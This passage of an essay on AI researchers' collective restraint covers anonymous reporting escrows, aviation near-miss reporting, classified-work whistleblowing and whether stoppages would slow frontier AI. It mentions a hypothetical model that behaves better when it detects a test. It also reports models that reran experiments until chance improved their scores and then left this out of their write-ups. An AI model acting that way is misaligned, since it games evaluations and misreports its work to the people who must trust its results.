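The lock relies on a method called secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the attacker's identifier determines a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The first survivor's device sends one point on the line, at step 1 and height 10. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so the database can't find the key. The second survivor's device sends another point, at step 2 and height 13. Only one line passes through both points, and following it back to step 0 gives 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic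 that hides patterns. If the lock should open only after three reports, they use a curve that takes three points to determine.

There isn't much evidence about how well this works. Callisto says that students who visited its site were several times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, but people who look up a reporting site may already be more inclined to report. Nobody seems to have built an escrow for AI safety concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions, but it deals with people one at a time.

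### Five engineers and one model

Suppose a company plans to let a new model run its own experiments, and five engineers each know part of what is wrong:

- A knows that the model behaves better when it detects a test.
- B knows that some test questions leaked into its training data.
- C knows that a monitoring system was off for nine days.
- D knows that a manager removed a failed result from the safety report.
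- E knows that the company moved the start date forward by a month.

Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that the company is about to rely on a model whose tests mean very little.

Callisto matches reports by the attacker's identity, but these engineers would be describing five different problems. The escrow would have to offer a fixed list of labels, such as the model's name combined with "invalid safety tests". A, B and D might choose that label, while C might choose "monitoring" and E "rushed release". A broader label, such as the model's name alone, would match all five but also people with unrelated complaints.

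Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also makes true ones rarer. The table assumes that each engineer has a 50 percent chance of filing a report and, if they file, an 80 percent chance of choosing the common label. The last column also assumes that ten other people file unrelated reports, spread at random over 50 labels.

| Reports needed | Chance that the five engineers match | Chance of a false match among the ten others |
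|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 62% |
| 3 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.2% |

With a threshold of two, someone would have to screen the matches before anything reached a regulator. Callisto's counsellor could do this well, because a lawyer who speaks to each person in private can find out that two reports are unrelated and close the match without naming anyone.

A manager could also attack the system from inside with fake reports. If the threshold is three and one engineer has filed a genuine report, two fake ones would unlock it. To make this harder, the escrow could allow each verified employee only one report per label and have the counsellor question everyone before introducing them, though a manager with two loyal subordinates might still succeed.

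The short list of labels creates another weakness, because someone who stole the database could scramble all 50 labels and see which ones appeared in it. Callisto's design deals with this by having separate servers help scramble each identifier, so a thief can't test guesses alone. An AI escrow would need at least that much protection, ideally with servers controlled by organisations that the companies don't fund.

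Encryption doesn't protect a reporter if only a few people could have known the facts. If six people saw the failed result that D reported, the company would have six suspects as soon as it read the complaint, and access logs might cut that to two. Pooling can give some cover, because the company might not know whether one person wrote the report or five did. But if a senior researcher was the only employee with access to all five facts, the company could blame that researcher for a report they had never seen. The counsellor could reduce both risks by telling the regulator what to ask for, such as every draft of the safety report, instead of passing on the facts.

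An escrow can also delay a warning. An engineer who would have gone to the attorney general alone may leave a report in the escrow and feel they have done their duty. A time limit would help. If no match arrived within, say, 60 days, the system could prompt the engineer to choose between reporting alone, extending the wait and withdrawing the report.

### Pooled reports in aviation

For half a century, pilots have had a way to pool what they know. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

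The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its analysts read each report, call the author if something is unclear, and remove names and other identifying details before adding it to a public database. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards. The system has collected more than two million reports.

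The FAA also generally will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, although crimes and accidents don't qualify.

An equivalent for AI could suit the five engineers better than an encrypted escrow, because a trained reader can notice that reports of a leaked test and a missing result concern the same problem even if the engineers labelled them differently. The engineers would have to trust that reader with their names for a while. They might if the body was independent, kept no names after checking a report and had a long record of protecting people, but a new body would have no such record.

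The immunity is harder to copy. Pilots mostly fear punishment by the FAA, which can promise not to punish them, but AI engineers mostly fear their employer. Many airlines run separate programmes in which reports go to a committee from the company, the regulator and usually the pilots' union, and the airline agrees not to discipline people for most honest mistakes. Frontier companies could sign a similar agreement, and the DeepMind unions could ask for one. It would probably work best for lapses such as the monitoring system that was off for nine days. Executives would be less willing to protect someone who reported them for deciding to start early.

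Removing names also protects people better in a big industry. A near-miss report could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few technical details might identify the company, the model and the team. The body would have to publish less than NASA does, perhaps only a warning that several companies had found the same flaw in a type of test.

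### When the work is secret

Staff doing classified work lose most of these options. SB 53 doesn't cover risks arising from the federal government's lawful activity, the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. An engineer working under Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon would have to rely mainly on defence contracting law.

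That law does protect contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with a Defense Department contract. They can report it to an inspector general (an agency's internal investigator), Congress, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. But they may share classified details only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know, which rules out journalists, most colleagues and nearly all AI safety organisations.

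Intelligence work has its own procedure. A contractor's employee can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. An employee who wants to go to the committees directly must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for doing so securely.

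The government can remove someone from the project by withdrawing their security clearance, even if the company wants to keep them. Federal rules forbid doing this to punish a lawful report, but courts have mostly refused to review the reasons for clearance decisions since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988.

Someone who gives national defence secrets to the press can be imprisoned for up to ten years per offence under the Espionage Act, and American courts haven't accepted the public interest as a defence. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, who had worked for an intelligence contractor, to five years and three months for sending one classified report to a news site. Britain's Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence either, which matters to DeepMind's staff in London.

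Secrecy makes it especially hard for groups to raise concerns. The five engineers might hold clearances for different parts of a project, and A could commit a crime by telling B about the tests. They also couldn't put the facts into a private escrow. But they could report separately to the same inspector general, whose staff could match the reports as NASA's analysts do. An inspector general could also offer a secure form with common labels, so that employees with clearances didn't have to find each other first.

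This would depend on an official whom the president can remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. Engineers who doubted that the next inspector general would act could still refuse to work on the project without giving a reason. That would break no secrecy law, but their colleagues would learn nothing from it.

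## Would collective restraint slow AI, and should researchers have that power?

If an engineer quietly refuses secret work, the work may go on at the same speed. Even a large and open refusal would slow AI only if the company couldn't easily replace the people who stopped and no rival was close behind. If it did slow AI, a few hundred unelected specialists would hold power over everyone else.

### How long would a stoppage delay AI?

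Suppose a company normally makes one month of progress every month, and some of its staff stop work for M months. They account for a share s of its progress. The company makes up a share r of what it loses, by hiring people, moving staff from other teams or handing the work to AI. It then falls behind its old schedule by

s × (1 − r) × M months.

If the people who stop work account for 40 percent of the company's progress and the company makes up half the loss, a six-month stoppage delays it by 1.2 months.

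Seniority matters because some people account for much more progress than others. Suppose the top 50 of 1,000 researchers produce 40 percent of the progress and the other 950 share the rest equally. Then s is 40 percent if the top 50 stop, but only about 13 percent if 200 of the others do. Real shares are hard to measure. A company with more ideas than chips to test them on might hardly slow down after losing a fifth of its researchers, while another might have to halt a training run because the three people who understood it had left.

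A stoppage also has to delay the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has built. Suppose everyone at the leading company stops work for six months, the company can't replace them, and a rival is three months behind. The rival catches up after three months and is three months ahead when the leader's staff return. The six-month stoppage has therefore delayed the frontier by only three months.

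With more companies, each one's total is the months it trails the leader plus the months it loses in the stoppage. The smallest total is the delay at the frontier. In the table, company A leads B by three months and C by seven.

| Who stops | A's total | B's total | C's total | Delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for six months | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 months |
| A and B for six months | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 months |
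| A and B for twelve months | 12 | 15 | 7 | 7 months |
| All three for twelve months | 12 | 15 | 19 | 12 months |

This assumes that the companies still working keep their old pace. They would go faster if they hired the people who had walked out, and slower if they had relied on copying the leader's methods.

If only one leading company stopped work, it would probably delay the frontier very little, because the leading companies are now so close together. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a capabilities index run by the research group Epoch AI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The index compares released models, so a company could be further ahead in private.

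A stoppage at every American company might delay AI by about six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would need roughly that long to catch up if the United States paused alone. Mantell and Stewart estimate that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model matches the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

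### Replacing one person or hundreds

"Someone else will do it" is closest to true when the person who stops is one researcher with common skills, because a company can fill a single vacancy from its applicants. If 500 researchers stop together, it has to find 500 replacements at once, and most people with the right experience already work for its rivals. Hiring them would slow the rivals down, so frontier research as a whole would recover less than the company's own research did. Hiring a mathematician from a university would add to the total number of frontier researchers, but the mathematician would need time to learn the job.

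A long stoppage also has less effect each month as the company recovers. Suppose all the researchers stop, and the company makes up none of the lost work in the first month, a tenth in the second, two tenths in the third and so on. It loses 4.5 months of progress in the first six months, but only 5.5 months over a full year, because from the eleventh month it makes up all the lost work.

Frontier researchers still seem to be scarce. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, a 2025 paper, cites Haydn Belfield's argument that high demand for AI talent and its limited supply have helped employee campaigns. The pay that companies offer elite researchers also suggests scarcity. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists employee resistance among the reasons that organisations abandon AI systems, along with factors such as cost and poor performance. But getting one company to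 drop a contract doesn't slow frontier AI development if others take over the work, as happened with Project Maven.

Scarce skills don't guarantee that a walkout will hurt the employer, either. The New York Times Tech Guild, a union of the newspaper's technology staff, organised a strike on Election Day but failed to disrupt operations, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). A chatbot would probably keep answering customers and earning the company money during a walkout too. That would weaken a strike meant to force a quick concession, but would matter less if the aim was only to delay the next model.

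### How much research can AI do alone?

AI has taken over much of the engineering. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, Axios reported. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) cites the evaluation group METR's estimates of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. That time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026.

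Models have done much worse at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. That figure fell to 15 percent once Owen and Bye accounted for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

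Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance made their scores look better, then left this out of their write-ups or barely mentioned it. People would therefore have had to check everything. Two newer models didn't match the human paper's result either, even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

But most human researchers wouldn't come up with a publishable training method on that budget either. The result is good evidence that AI can't yet replace a company's most inventive people, and weaker evidence that it can't replace the others.

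*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar split between engineering and judgement. Agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results.

These limits may not last long. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) later tested models on a wider range of the group's work, and the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because a model can earn partial credit on a task it fails.

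Partial automation could increase researchers' leverage for a while. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one. As long as people must do even one essential task, such as noticing a false result, a unanimous walkout would also hold up all the automated work.

But few walkouts would be unanimous, and automation reduces the number of people a company needs. Suppose a company once needed 1,000 researchers to work at full speed and now needs 100 to direct AI agents. If 800 had walked out before automation, the company would have lost most of its progress. Now the 200 who stayed could keep it at full speed, and an organiser would have to persuade more than 900 people to stop before the company slowed at all.

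If AI can eventually do all of the researchers' work, even a unanimous walkout won't delay anything. Companies have good reason to automate research, because the first to do so could gain a decisive advantage, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out. Google DeepMind says in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon that the model hasn't reached the company's thresholds for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 30 percent that Google DeepMind would report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

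### Act now or wait?

Researchers who wait may lose their leverage, but those who act now may find too few colleagues alarmed enough to join them. A month of delay could also be worth more later, when models are more dangerous and safety researchers have better systems to study. Suppose a stoppage today would delay frontier AI development by three months, and a stoppage next year would delay it by one month. Waiting makes sense only if a month of delay next year is worth more than three times as much as a month now.

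Staff could gather signatures now for a later stoppage, but they would have to set the trigger early enough. A pledge to stop work once AI can run a research project alone would take effect just as the company stopped needing them. They could also use their current leverage to win rules that would remain in force after they lost it, such as a requirement for a person to approve each training run.

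Outsiders might not notice when researchers had lost their leverage. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Employees might therefore be the only people who could tell how much of the research still depended on them.

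### If only the cautious stop

The people most worried about AI are the most likely to join a stoppage, so it would most harm the companies that employ them. The lead could pass to a company where hardly anyone had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Within a company, too, the people least worried about safety would be left in charge of the work.

A stoppage could therefore delay AI and still make it more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company builds the first superintelligent AI and 20 percent if a careless one does. If the careless company has a 30 percent chance of building it first, the overall risk is 13 percent. If a stoppage raises that chance to 60 percent, the risk becomes 16 percent. The extra time would have to cut the risk by nearly a fifth to bring it back to 13 percent.

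Pledges with a threshold at every leading company are meant to prevent this, but they can't bind companies whose staff don't join. Scher and colleagues accept the objection and conclude that a halt must cover all countries. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above a certain size and track the chips needed for them. Researchers can't sign a treaty for their governments, but they could stop work for less time than a foreign rival would need to catch up. If American companies are six months ahead of China, a three-month stoppage would leave them with a three-month lead.

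Supporters can also argue that the main audience is the government. Officials have known for years that researchers are worried. In a 2022 survey that Fortune (2026) cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. An official could reasonably wonder why people who believed that kept going to work. If a thousand of them gave up three months' pay, that would be better evidence that they meant it. But a president determined to win the AI race might respond by helping the companies replace them.

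A delay would also give safety researchers more time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A three-month delay could help if safety staff kept working and had access to the newest models, but it would do little if they joined the walkout.

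However, a leading company that spends three months of its lead on safety now may have no time to spare when it builds something more dangerous. Scott Alexander's case for staying at the leading companies depends on their saving their lead for that moment. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training after alarming incidents in 2026. They will therefore give up some time for safety, but neither has shown that it would do so for months while a rival caught up.

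### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In a 1985 essay, excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

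Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb project, which employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and tested its first weapon less than seven months after he left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues couldn't act on them. Security agents had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat easily showed that the accusation was false, but he still had to pretend he was leaving because he was worried about his wife.

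Many of the other scientists had also joined mainly because of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. The scientists had never agreed in advance on what would make them stop, and Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that no one else left on moral grounds.

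If Rotblat meant to slow the bomb by leaving, he failed. But he also no longer wanted to help make it, which would have been a reason to leave even if someone had replaced him the next morning. Leo Szilard reasoned similarly in July 1945, when he asked fellow scientists to sign a petition against using the bomb on Japan. He wrote in the covering letter that going on record mattered "however small the chance" of influencing events.

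A researcher who cares mainly about the effect of leaving should ask who would take over the work, whether colleagues would follow, and whether they would have more influence by staying. One who cares about integrity has to decide what they are willing to help build. Someone who leaves for that reason shouldn't claim to have slowed AI, and doesn't need to apologise if they haven't.

Leaving can also have effects that nobody could have predicted. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes leaving after a failed attempt to stop Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon. Unlike Rotblat, Turner was free to publish his reasons.

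### Refusing to work and vetoing a programme

Voters can vote out elected officials over national defence, but not AI researchers. If a few hundred researchers stop a lawful national programme, they take a decision away from the public, even if they are right about the danger. They may understand the models better than officials do, but they know less about foreign threats.

Some of the bomb's builders agreed. Edward Teller turned down Szilard's request for support, writing on July 4, 1945, that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" shouldn't give scientists a voice in its use. He thought their job was to get the facts to the public. In June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, had told the government that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems the bomb raised.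 Yet in the same report they advised the government on one of those problems, writing that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

Szilard thought secrecy gave scientists more responsibility, because the public didn't know there was a choice to make. His argument applies well to classified AI projects and to models that companies keep for internal use. It is weaker for AI in general, which voters and politicians now discuss often.

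In February 2026 the Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't control how the armed forces use its product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that he wouldn't let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses (Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). A defence official said legality was the Pentagon's responsibility "as the end user" (IBTimes UK's *Why Pete Hegseth Is Demanding Anthropic Remove Its AI Safety Limits*). When Anthropic kept its limits, Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk and said military contractors could no longer do business with it, TechInformed reported.

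The national security case for continuing AI research is strongest when a hostile state is close to the same capability. If American physicists had quit the atomic bomb project in 1942 and Germany had then built a bomb, few people would now admire their restraint.

Researchers can reply that their refusal to build something leaves the government free to find others who will. Democracies rarely force civilians to develop weapons, even when voters support the programme. Teller himself accepted a version of this distinction when he told Szilard that he would quit if he came to share Szilard's moral objections, but would hardly start protesting.

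Collective restraint needs more justification the more effective it is, because an effective refusal is harder to distinguish from a veto. If one researcher in a thousand refuses to work on a government programme, the programme continues and nobody has overruled the government. If the only hundred people who can do the work refuse together, they have in effect vetoed it.

A short stoppage that ends regardless of what the government decides is easier to defend, because it gives officials time to respond without making the decision for them. A public refusal is also easier to defend than a secret slowdown like the "research strikes" that DeepMind staff have considered, because voters can't judge a slowdown they don't know about. Sabotage would be harder still to defend, since it would destroy other people's work.

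Private companies develop much of frontier AI. Executives and investors have mostly decided how fast OpenAI and Anthropic advance, so staff who stopped commercial work there wouldn't usually be overruling elected legislators.

During the Anthropic dispute, Salon (2026) quoted the argument that constitutional protections in the military rely on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". This argument doesn't apply to a researcher who refuses a lawful order to build a dangerous model. But if AI took over the research, there might be nobody left to refuse even an unlawful order.

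### The same tools in other hands

A pledge or a strike can serve people who want AI to go faster. Staff could promise to resign if their company paused training, or if it supported a law that would reduce the value of their shares. Managers might believe this threat more readily than a restraint pledge because the signers, like the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023, could continue the same work elsewhere.

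Staff could also obstruct a democratic decision to slow down. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would need inspectors to examine AI chips and check how companies used them. Engineers who thought the treaty gave away America's lead could refuse to help. A safety advocate who supports the right to refuse would have to accept that these engineers had it too, and argue with them about the treaty.

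Employers can influence whether most of their researchers support or oppose a pause. JS Tan told Jacobin that technology companies have targeted AI ethics and content moderation teams in layoffs since 2022, partly to regain power over their workforce. If frontier companies laid off their most safety-minded researchers, those who remained would be more likely to organise against a pause than for one.
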